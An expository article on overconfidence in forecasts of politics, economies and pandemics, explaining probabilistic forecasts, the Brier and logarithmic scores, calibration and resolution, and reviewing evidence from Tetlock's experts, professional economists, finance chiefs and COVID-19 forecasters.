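# Overconfidence in Forecasts of Societies and Economies, and Probabilistic Forecasting as a Remedy

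## What a probabilistic forecast is and how it is scored

Probabilistic forecasting means stating the chance of a future event as a number and scoring that number once the outcome is known. Weather services have done this for decades. Most forecasts about politics and the economy are given in words instead, and can seldom be checked afterwards. A typical example is "a recession is a real possibility," which the speaker can defend whether or not a recession follows.

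Serious people often make statements of this kind. In *The Crisis Next Time*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) expects a severe or protracted American slump "at some point in the not-too-distant future", and describes the causes he lists as possibilities "rather than a forecast". In *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, Pringle (2026) reported a warning from the consultancy Oxford Economics under a headline with no date or probability. Such warnings may be useful, but it is hard to say what would count against them.

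To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a source that decides whether the event happened. An example would be a 15% probability that, by 31 December 2028, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American business cycles, will have announced that a US recession began in 2027. Economists do answer similar questions. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a poll that asked macroeconomists when the next recession would start, and the most common answer was 2029 or later. The economists also gave a central forecast for growth and the values they thought growth had a 10% and a 90% chance of staying below.

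Writing a good question takes care. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 344 questions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, wrote for a forecasting tournament. Most were yes-or-no questions with a deadline, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Others were conditional, such as how likely another North Korean nuclear test would be if a UN committee added names to its list, and how likely if it did not. Only the forecast whose condition was met could be scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, apply a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it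 means. The phrase "formally declared nuclear power" proved open to dispute, even though the forecasters' instructions required an official declaration and at least one verifiable test explosion.

The number in a probabilistic forecast is a subjective probability, a figure from 0 to 1 for how likely a person thinks an outcome is. No single outcome can show that 60% was wrong. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the difference between 60% and 90% appears only over many forecasts, where one expects about 60 of 100 events given 60% to happen and about 90 of 100 given 90%. Philosophers still disagree over whether a probability is a degree of belief, a frequency or a physical property. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a method that first picks the features of a situation that matter and then turns them into a number.

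A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past, and it can depend heavily on which cases are counted. When Tetlock and colleagues asked about the spread of nuclear weapons, they counted only countries with a plausible path to acquiring them and found 5 changes in 42 cases over 25 years, or 12%. Counting every state in the world, including Iceland and Fiji, would have made the base rate tiny.

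Societies and economies are complex systems, made up of many people, firms and governments whose responses to one another can produce outcomes that none of them intended. Unlike the weather, they also respond to forecasts. Firms that believe a recession forecast may put off hiring, which brings the recession nearer, while a central bank that believes it may cut interest rates and hold the recession off. Small errors about the present can also grow over the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. In such a system few statements about the future warrant near-certainty, and a forecaster who makes many near-certain ones is probably claiming knowledge that nobody has.

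### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used the word for three different things. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. A student who thinks her score was the best in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced herself. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5, but twenty of them scored above 5, their judgments show overprecision, which means they are too certain.

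The three kinds of overconfidence do not always occur together. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others; after an easy one, the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy explain that this happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their estimates of both shift toward what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others shift further. The tournament forecasters fit the pattern, since they overstated the chance that their forecasts were right but ranked their own expertise too low. When asked in the second year to place themselves in one of five equal groups by expertise, they gave an average answer of 2.44, while an unbiased group would average 3.

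Overprecision is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence, and it matters most for forecasts of wars, elections and growth rates. When people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, their range contains the true answer less than half the time. In yes-or-no forecasts, the equivalent error is an overstated probability. Moore and Healy caution that overestimation and overprecision cannot be told apart on a question with two answers. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overestimates both her chance of being right and the precision of her knowledge.

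Psychologists also use the term over-extremity, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than one's ability to tell cases apart justifies. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measures this with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It fits a line that converts stated log-odds into the log-odds of what happened. A slope of 1 means no distortion, and a slope below 1 means over-extremity. Novices who judged whether images of blood cells were cancerous began with a slope of about 0.29. If they had no bias toward either answer, that slope would mean that cells they called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 65% of the time.

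### Calibration, resolution and coverage

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, Moore and colleagues grouped forecasts by the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely, then checked how often those outcomes happened in each group.

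Höltgen uses a looser definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happened. This is enough for some purposes (an insurer with identical policies needs to know only how many claims will arrive), but it can hide overconfidence when forecasts with different probabilities are grouped together. For example, a forecaster might give 90% to fifty events, of which 35 happen, and 10% to another fifty, of which 15 happen. The probabilities and the events both total 50, but the forecaster was too sure in both groups, because the events happened 70% of the time in the first and 30% in the second.

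Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated without any resolution. Moore and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who says "50%" every morning in a city where it rains on half of all days. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that reliable (calibrated) forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative.

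For quantities such as inflation or growth, the matching idea is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges a forecaster gave. Ranges running from the 10th to the 90th percentile, like those in the FT-Booth survey, should contain the outcome eight times in ten. A single quarter's growth figure is almost no evidence of whether they do. Good coverage is also not enough, since anyone can achieve it by giving enormous ranges most of the time. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (Gültekin and Akıncı, 2025) describes the usual failure, which is giving ranges that are too narrow. When people gave ranges meant to hold the middle half of the possibilities, the truth fell outside them far more than half the time.

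### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A score turns a record of forecasts into one number. The oldest in wide use comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. He proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to keep verification from distorting the forecasts. He wrote that under many schemes a forecaster could score better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by saying what he thought, partly because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather.

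The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. For N forecasts, with f the stated probability and x equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, also averaged over forecasts. If f is the forecast probability of the event, a forecast scores −ln(f) if the event occurs and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Lower is again better, but the score has no upper limit.

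| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Over most of the scale the two rules rank forecasts in much the same way. They differ at the bottom of the table, where lowering the probability of an event that happens from 10% to 1% adds little to the Brier penalty but doubles the logarithmic one. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later successes cannot make up for. Tetlock and colleagues avoided this by treating every 0 as 0.01 and every 1 as 0.99. This is sensible, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and it can greatly affect the scores when the events are rare disasters.

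Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability actually believed. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) finds the definition already in a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². So

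expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report, p, does not affect q(1 − q). The other part of the expected score, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest when she reports what she believes. Reporting 90% when she believes 70% adds 0.04 to it. *Calibration in Context* (2026) calls a scoring rule strictly proper when, as here, the honest report has a better expected score than any other. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest only at p = q.

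Without the squaring, the score would train people to be overconfident. If the penalty were just the gap between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Tetlock and colleagues note that forecasters often shade their numbers away from whichever mistake they would find more distasteful, such as missing a war. A proper rule also discourages this, because shading worsens a forecaster's expected score. That only works on forecasters who want the best expected score, and someone who mainly wants first place on a leaderboard may prefer to gamble. Moore and colleagues, who ranked their forecasters on leaderboards, compare extreme forecasts made soon after a question opens to a batter "swinging for the fences", though they do not attribute these forecasts to the rankings.

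Brier scores are reported on two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gap for every possible outcome, including "it does not happen". For a yes-or-no question this doubles the usual score, so that it runs from 0 to 2 and constant 50% forecasts score 0.5 instead of 0.25. Some recent work, including *Calibration in Context*, uses the original formula. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than constant 50% forecasts on the 0-to-1 scale but better on the 0-to-2 scale.

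### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven happen. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the seven and 0.81 for each of the other three. These errors total 2.50, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.25. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would also have scored 0.25.

The score is the sum of two terms. The calibration term is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The other term, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, comes from the mix of hits and misses among the ten events, and no single probability given to all ten could have removed it. Saying 70% each time would have scored exactly 0.21. On the logarithmic rule, the forecaster gets 0.76, compared with 0.61 for saying 70% and 0.69 for saying 50%, so the overconfident forecaster does worse here than someone who claims no knowledge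 of the events.

Ten events are too few to show that a forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten in the long run will still see seven or fewer successes out of ten about 7% of the time. With a hundred events, seventy or fewer successes would be almost impossible for such a forecaster. These calculations assume that the events are independent, and in economics they often are not. A single financial crisis can settle forecasts about growth, unemployment, share prices and an election at once, so a hundred resolved questions may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would.

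### Three parts of a score

When a forecaster uses several different probabilities, the Brier score splits into three parts, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it in this form:

Brier score = calibration term + uncertainty − resolution

Put all the forecasts that share the same probability fₖ into a group of size nₖ. Write x̄ₖ for the share of events in that group that happened and x̄ for the share that happened overall. Then

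calibration term = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − x̄ₖ)²
uncertainty = x̄(1 − x̄)
resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)²

N is the number of forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues print 1/11 where 1/N belongs, apparently by mistake, since 11 is the number of steps on their probability scale. The calibration term measures miscalibration. It is zero when forecast probabilities match observed frequencies and grows as they diverge. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes it as the general difficulty of the problem. It peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen. Resolution is the only term that lowers the score, and it increases when a forecaster sorts events into groups that happen with different frequencies.

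Siegert has a simpler way of reading the parts. The calibration term is how much the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency observed when that probability was given. The resolution is how much the score would then worsen if every forecast were replaced with the overall frequency.

Suppose the forecaster in the worked example also gives ten more events a 10% chance each, and one of them happens. Eight of the twenty events have now happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecasts differ from the observed frequency by 0.2 in the first group and by 0 in the second, so the calibration term is the average of 0.2² and 0², which is 0.02. The groups' frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1, each differ from the overall frequency of 0.4 by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The score is 0.02 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.17.

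A forecaster who gave all twenty events their base rate of 40% would be perfectly calibrated, with a calibration term of zero, but her resolution would also be zero and her score would be 0.24. The overconfident forecaster easily beats her because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration is therefore a less serious fault than ignorance, and anyone who knows a forecaster's record can correct for the miscalibration with arithmetic.

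In Brier's example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who varied his probabilities scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

The constant forecast is a useful benchmark, but it can be too hard or too easy to beat. It is too hard when it uses the frequency observed afterwards, which nobody could have known in advance. Tetlock and colleagues make this point about the base rates they compare with their experts. It is too easy when recent values help predict the next one, as in Siegert's example of European summer temperatures. Siegert uses the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible value, it squares the gap between the forecast probability of ending at or below that value and the outcome (1 if that happened, 0 if not), then adds up the results, so lower is better. The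 forecasts scored 0.138 degrees and long-run frequencies scored 0.22, but a simple rule based partly on the previous year's temperature scored 0.18. Measured against that rule, the forecasts' resolution fell by almost half. Recent values also help predict growth, inflation and government popularity, so beating the historical average on these may be weak evidence of skill.

Scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly either. When only 12% of the events happen, as in the 25-year nuclear questions, a forecaster who gives every event a 0% chance earns a Brier score of 0.12, which would be very good on a set of close elections.

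### The argument for scored probabilities

The case for probabilistic forecasting as a remedy for overconfidence consists of four claims, each of which needs the one before it.

1. Forecasts about societies and economies are surer than their record allows. Moore and colleagues point to Tetlock's long survey of political experts, who were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than well-read outsiders. Difficulty complicates the finding, because people overestimate themselves most on hard questions, and researchers have a taste for hard questions.

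2. Scored probabilities expose the excess. Verbal estimates are difficult to score, average or compare, and so leave it unclear what a good forecast would have been. Numbers remove that excuse, provided that enough questions resolve and that the questions people can score are also the ones they care about.

3. Training, selecting and combining forecasters removes much of the excess. The tournament's forecasters were close to calibrated, and an hour of training brought them closer. Scoring by itself may do less: *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites experiments in which neither learning the outcomes nor facing a proper scoring rule improved people's calibration.

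4. The gain carries over to distant and important questions. Here the evidence is thinnest. IARPA's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and the agency tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance, whereas a nuclear war in the next quarter-century is both remote in time and, one hopes, improbable. Tetlock and colleagues set two camps against each other on this point. Radical Skeptics think that long-range forecasting in world politics soon becomes futile, as small causes compound. Moderate Meliorists expect accuracy to fall at different speeds on different topics, and to survive for some slow-moving ones. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1997 to test them could not receive a final score until 2022.

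## The record of expert forecasts in politics and economics

### Tetlock's political experts

The 25-year forecasts were part of a much larger project. From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from people whose work involved forecasting and scored them against the outcomes. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. Collins, in the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their fields.

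Tetlock offered three possible answers to each question. For an election, they might be that the governing party would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground. For economic growth, they might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a 70% chance.

Accounts of the project differ on its size. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted a talk by Tetlock, reports 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios reports more than 82,000 predictions. Both figures are probably right, since each forecast consisted of three probabilities and a third of 82,000 is about 27,000.

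The experts were overconfident, most visibly at the ends of the probability scale. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and that about 25% of those they had called certain did not. The scale had only eleven steps, so an expert who thought an event had a 3% chance had to choose between 0 and 10%. This rounding explains a few of the "impossible" events that happened, but far fewer than 15%. The experts were also overconfident when they were less than certain. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment website, they were right 60% of the time when they were 80% sure.

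Tetlock found that the experts did slightly better than an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each of the three answers a one-third chance. They did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models that forecast a variable from its own past and from related variables. They easily beat Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people with no special knowledge. Experts were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it, and years of experience did not improve their accuracy.

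A forecaster can know a good deal and still score close to the chimpanzee if she is overconfident. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2 with lower scores better, the chimpanzee scores 0.67 by giving three possible answers equal probabilities. Suppose she gives her favourite answer 80% and the other two 10% each, and her favourite turns out right 60% of the time. Her average score is 0.62. With the same knowledge, she would have scored 0.56 by giving her favourite 60% and the others 20% each. Overconfidence therefore removes more than half of her lead over the chimpanzee.

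### Were the experts no better than chance?

Tetlock rejects the common view that the project proved experts forecast no better than chance. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner complain that cynics use the results to justify "populist know-nothingism". They point out that averaging obscures the difference between two groups of experts, one of which had modest but real insight.

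Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock's test favoured random guessing, because Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only plausible answers. Any expert would have easily beaten random guessing if the options had included growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts this but thinks random guessing is the wrong standard, because anyone can easily predict more of the same, and the experts did worse than that rule.

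The experts might also argue that they had nothing at stake in the survey and answered many of the questions off the top of their heads. This may explain some of the inaccuracy, but it is a weak excuse for the overconfidence, because someone who has given a question little thought has good reason to assign the three outcomes similar probabilities.

The project therefore supports a narrower claim than the popular one. Knowledge improved forecasts only up to a point, which Gardner and Tetlock place near the knowledge of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. They say that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add almost nothing beyond it. But confidence kept rising with expertise.

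### Foxes and hedgehogs

Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Tetlock called the two styles hedgehog and fox, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a fragment of Greek poetry. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and piece together information that may conflict. Most experts fell between the two extremes, and the groups overlapped.

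Hedgehogs called outcomes "certain" or "impossible" far more often than foxes did. They were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", and they tended to pile up reasons for the conclusion they preferred, while foxes said "maybe" and changed direction in mid-argument. Gardner and Tetlock say that hedgehogs did considerably worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes narrowly beat rules that predicted more of the same. Foxes were better than hedgehogs at both calibration and discrimination (also called resolution), so their advantage did not come from caution alone.

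Foxes and hedgehogs also differed in how they responded to surprises. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the amount by which a forecaster's confidence in a theory should fall after an outcome that the theory made unlikely. Tetlock calculated that foxes lowered their confidence by about 59% of this amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs instead became more confident in the theory.

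Hedgehogs defended their records by saying that a forecast had nearly come true, or that they had made the "right mistake" by warning of a danger that never arrived. Hardly any of them excused a rival's errors in the same way. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these arguments, and the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained. Some hedgehogs also argued that the questions covered too short a period to show the trends they believed in. But they believed in such different trends that at most a few of them could be right.

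The difference between foxes and hedgehogs is easy to exaggerate. Collins found that the average of all fox forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all hedgehog forecasts. The average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors pointed in different directions and cancelled out. Foxes were also more prone to inflating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again with the possibilities split into many scenarios, such as separatist election wins and referendum results. Probabilities that had added up to 1.0 now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. After the foxes scaled their probabilities back to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

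Experts continued to make overconfident political forecasts after the project. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the best experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, while the most overconfident gave 95% or 98%. When Trump won, the first group received a Brier score of 0.49 and the second at least 0.90, where higher scores are worse.

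### Economists and the ranges they give

Economists provide a longer record than political experts, and in some respects a better one. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected their forecasts of the American economy every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which now runs it, gives them a list of ranges, such as growth of 0 to 1% or 1 to 2%, and asks for the probability of each. About 35 forecasters usually answer. They are well trained, forecast for a living, and regularly learn how their forecasts turned out.

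Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, analysed 16,559 forecasts from that survey. On average, economists were 53% confident in the range they thought most likely, but the outcome fell within it only 23% of the time. The Irish Times (2024) reported that when they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a news item on the paper, notes that Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias. Some economists' forecasts were too high and others too low, which is why averages of the forecasts were more accurate than individual ones. According to Gaskell's summary of the findings, more experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, which offset their greater accuracy.

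Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) reached a more mixed conclusion from the same survey in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, which studied forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. For each forecast, they divided the squared gap between the outcome and the forecaster's average expectation by the variance, a measure of how widely the forecaster had spread the probabilities. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, this ratio averages 1. An economist who expects growth of 2% with a standard deviation of one point gets a ratio of 4 if growth turns out to be 4%. Any forecaster can miss by that much once, but an average of 4 over many years means that the stated ranges are far too narrow.

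In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro reported that forecasters' squared errors one to two years ahead averaged 2 to 4 times the variance they had expected. Their standard deviations should therefore have been about 1.4 to 2 times as large. If the errors follow a bell curve, ranges to which the forecasters gave an 80% chance would have contained the outcome between 48% and 64% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead the ratio fell below 1, so the forecasters were more accurate than they thought.

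These estimates have wide error bars. For growth, the ratio was clearly above 1 only at horizons longer than six quarters. For inflation, the error bars always included 1, so the data do not rule out that economists judged inflation correctly. The error bars are wide because forty years of data contain thousands of forecasts but only about forty annual growth figures. The 16,559 forecasts that Campbell and Moore studied also cover few outcomes.

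A second test by Bassetti and colleagues has firmer results. They asked whether economists who stated more uncertainty later made larger errors, and whether economists stated more uncertainty in years when errors turned out to be large. Nearly two years ahead, stated uncertainty was unrelated to later errors for growth and only mildly related for inflation. At short horizons the relationship was close to one-to-one. Average stated uncertainty did not rise before recessions, except in the COVID-19 crisis.

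### Why the two studies of economists differ

Campbell and Moore's result looks much worse for economists than Del Negro's, partly because the two studies count errors differently. If an economist considers growth of 2 to 3% most likely, Campbell and Moore count both 3.1% and 8% as misses. In Del Negro's ratio, an outcome of 3.1% hardly matters, while 8% matters a great deal. Campbell and Moore's method therefore tests whether economists put too much probability on one narrow range, and Del Negro's tests whether the whole spread of probabilities is wide enough for the errors that follow.

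They also treat the forecast horizon differently. The gap between 53% and 23% is an average over all the forecasts, whereas Del Negro separates forecasts made in the last quarter of a year, when most of the year's data are known, from those made almost two years earlier.

Some of the measured overconfidence may also come from rounding. Economists usually report round numbers and give many ranges a probability of zero, often when they think the chance is small but not nil. Bassetti and colleagues allow for this by treating the reported numbers as approximations of what the forecaster believes. The more common method takes every zero literally and yields about twice as much overconfidence at long horizons. They also cite Glas and Hartmann (2022), who found that only economists who round their answers underestimate uncertainty.

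These differences probably do not fully explain the disagreement between the two studies. If economists' ranges are wide enough in the months before a year ends, the range they think most likely should be right quite often in those months. An overall success rate of 23% would then require very poor results on the earlier forecasts. Both studies find that economists are overconfident about growth more than a year ahead, and that shared finding is safer to rely on than either estimate of how overconfident they are.

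### Finance chiefs and company analysts

The chief financial officers of American companies did worse than the economists. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked them over ten years to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index, giving a best guess and an 80% range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell within the range 36% of the time.

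Share prices are hard to predict, but the executives could have accounted for this by giving wider ranges. Even an executive with no view about the market could have done much better by copying the spread of past returns. The exact figure is uncertain because all the executives were forecasting the same index and the decade included two large falls in share prices. Ben-David and colleagues also found that companies with more overconfident executives tended to invest and borrow more. This suggests that the narrow ranges reflect something about how these executives make decisions and are not just careless survey answers, though it does not prove that overconfidence caused the spending.

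David Budescu and Ning Du also found a "strong and persistent pattern" of overconfidence among financial analysts, Fordham University reported. They examined over 200,000 annual earnings forecasts by more than 6,000 analysts, covering more than 5,000 companies.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, psychologists and statisticians at Cambridge, tested whether scientific training protects people from overconfidence. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), they surveyed 140 British experts, recruited through social media, and 2,086 members of the British public. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Everyone made four forecasts for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true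 answer. The researchers separately analysed the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

| Forecast for 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median forecast | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Most numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
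| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The experts' ranges should have contained the outcome 75% of the time, but they fell well short of that on every question. Their ranges were still far better than the public's, and their forecasts were more accurate. Of the experts who answered every question, only 22% had exactly three of the four outcomes inside their ranges, the number expected with perfect calibration. Among the most numerate members of the public, the figure was 4%.

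The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The first outcome was an official count, but the other three relied on estimates by a team at Imperial College London of how deadly the virus was, and an expert who disagreed with those estimates could have been right. The four questions also concerned a single pandemic, so they are not independent tests. These experts were not the scientists who advised the government, whom researchers find far harder to study.

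The experts expected too few British deaths, but they also thought the virus was about twice as deadly worldwide as the Imperial estimates implied. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, forecasters had overestimated the death toll. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found that only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case scenarios" predicted more deaths than occurred. Forecasters can therefore be overconfident in alarming forecasts as well as reassuring ones.

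### Forecasts of social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a test of how well social scientists predict changes in the attitudes and moods of whole societies. Teams received historical data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts, and forecast each month of the following year. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts using newer data.

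On average, the social scientists did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public or simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the latest value would continue. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. This partly conflicts with Tetlock's finding that experts forecast no better in their own field than outside it. However, Tetlock's experts answered from their heads, while these teams had data and time to build models.

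The tournament tested accuracy, not confidence. The results give a sense of how much confidence social scientists could justify, but they do not show that social scientists are overconfident. A team that cannot forecast more accurately than by repeating last month's value has little reason to give a narrower range than that method would support.

Attempts to predict the lives of individual families have had similarly limited success. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used detailed data on American children and their households to forecast outcomes such as eviction. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) re-examined the results for 1,103 families that the teams had not seen. Many teams beat a simple benchmark on eviction, but only slightly, and no team beat it on whether a parent would take part in job training.

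### Inflation and tariffs

Del Negro notes that forecasters' errors on both growth and inflation grew dramatically after the pandemic began. In 2020, economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters doubled their average uncertainty about the next year's growth. Their uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most of them were raising their inflation forecasts sharply.

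*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) tracks forecasters' uncertainty about inflation into 2026. It separates out the part that usually grows when they expect inflation to be further from the central bank's target. In 2024–2026, after inflation had come back down, forecasters' standard deviation was about 12% larger than expected from the distance to the target. Wider ranges are a sensible correction for people whose ranges have been too narrow, but two or three years of inflation figures cannot show whether these are wide enough.

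American tariffs have had a similar effect on what economists say. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the economists in its quarterly survey had, within three months, lowered their growth forecasts and raised their forecasts of inflation and the risk of recession. Several said that frequent changes in tariff policy had made their forecasts unusually uncertain. This admission is encouraging, but an economist can make it and still give too narrow a range.

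### Where overconfidence is small or reversed

The clearest exception to experts' overconfidence is the economists' short-range forecasts, in which they overstated their uncertainty. By the last months of a year, most of that year's data already exist, so forecasting the year's outcome is easy, and people tend to be underconfident on easy questions.

Tests of general knowledge show how strongly the difficulty of questions can affect overconfidence. *“Yes, we know!” (Over)confidence in general knowledge among Austrian entrepreneurs* reports that the entrepreneurs were underconfident by 8 percentage points on easy questions, almost exactly right on medium ones and overconfident by 49 points on hard ones. They were nearly as confident on the hard questions as on the easy ones (69% against 73%), but their accuracy fell from 81% to 20%. These were not forecasts, but the results are a reason to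 check how difficult the questions were before comparing the overconfidence of two groups of experts.

Gardner and Tetlock put weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professions. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions about the next few days and soon find out whether they were right. But Gardner and Tetlock say that weather forecasts more than a week ahead are no better than a coin flip.

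Political forecasts can also be nearly well calibrated. In IARPA's tournament for volunteers, Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, mostly on their most confident forecasts. The questions closed within months, and the organisers had designed the tournament to produce good forecasts, so conditions were much more favourable than those Tetlock's experts had faced.

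In the last exception, the forecasts were calibrated but had little resolution. The Survey of Professional Forecasters also asks economists for the probability that the American economy will shrink in each of the next few quarters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares their average answers with what happened in 195 quarters between 1971 and 2019, and finds them reasonably well calibrated at every horizon. But four quarters ahead, the economists could hardly tell which quarters the economy would shrink in.

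On a smaller set of 61 quarters, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.118 one quarter ahead, 0.144 two quarters ahead, and 0.177 four quarters ahead. Giving the same base rate every time would also have scored 0.177. One of the survey's most frequent participants did worse than that base rate when forecasting two quarters ahead.

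## Why societies and economies are hard to predict

A forecast can fail because its subject is hard to predict or because the forecaster did not allow for that difficulty. Only the second failure is overconfidence. An economist who knows very little about growth ten years from now can avoid overconfidence by giving a very wide range, provided that such ranges contain the outcome as often as the economist says they will.

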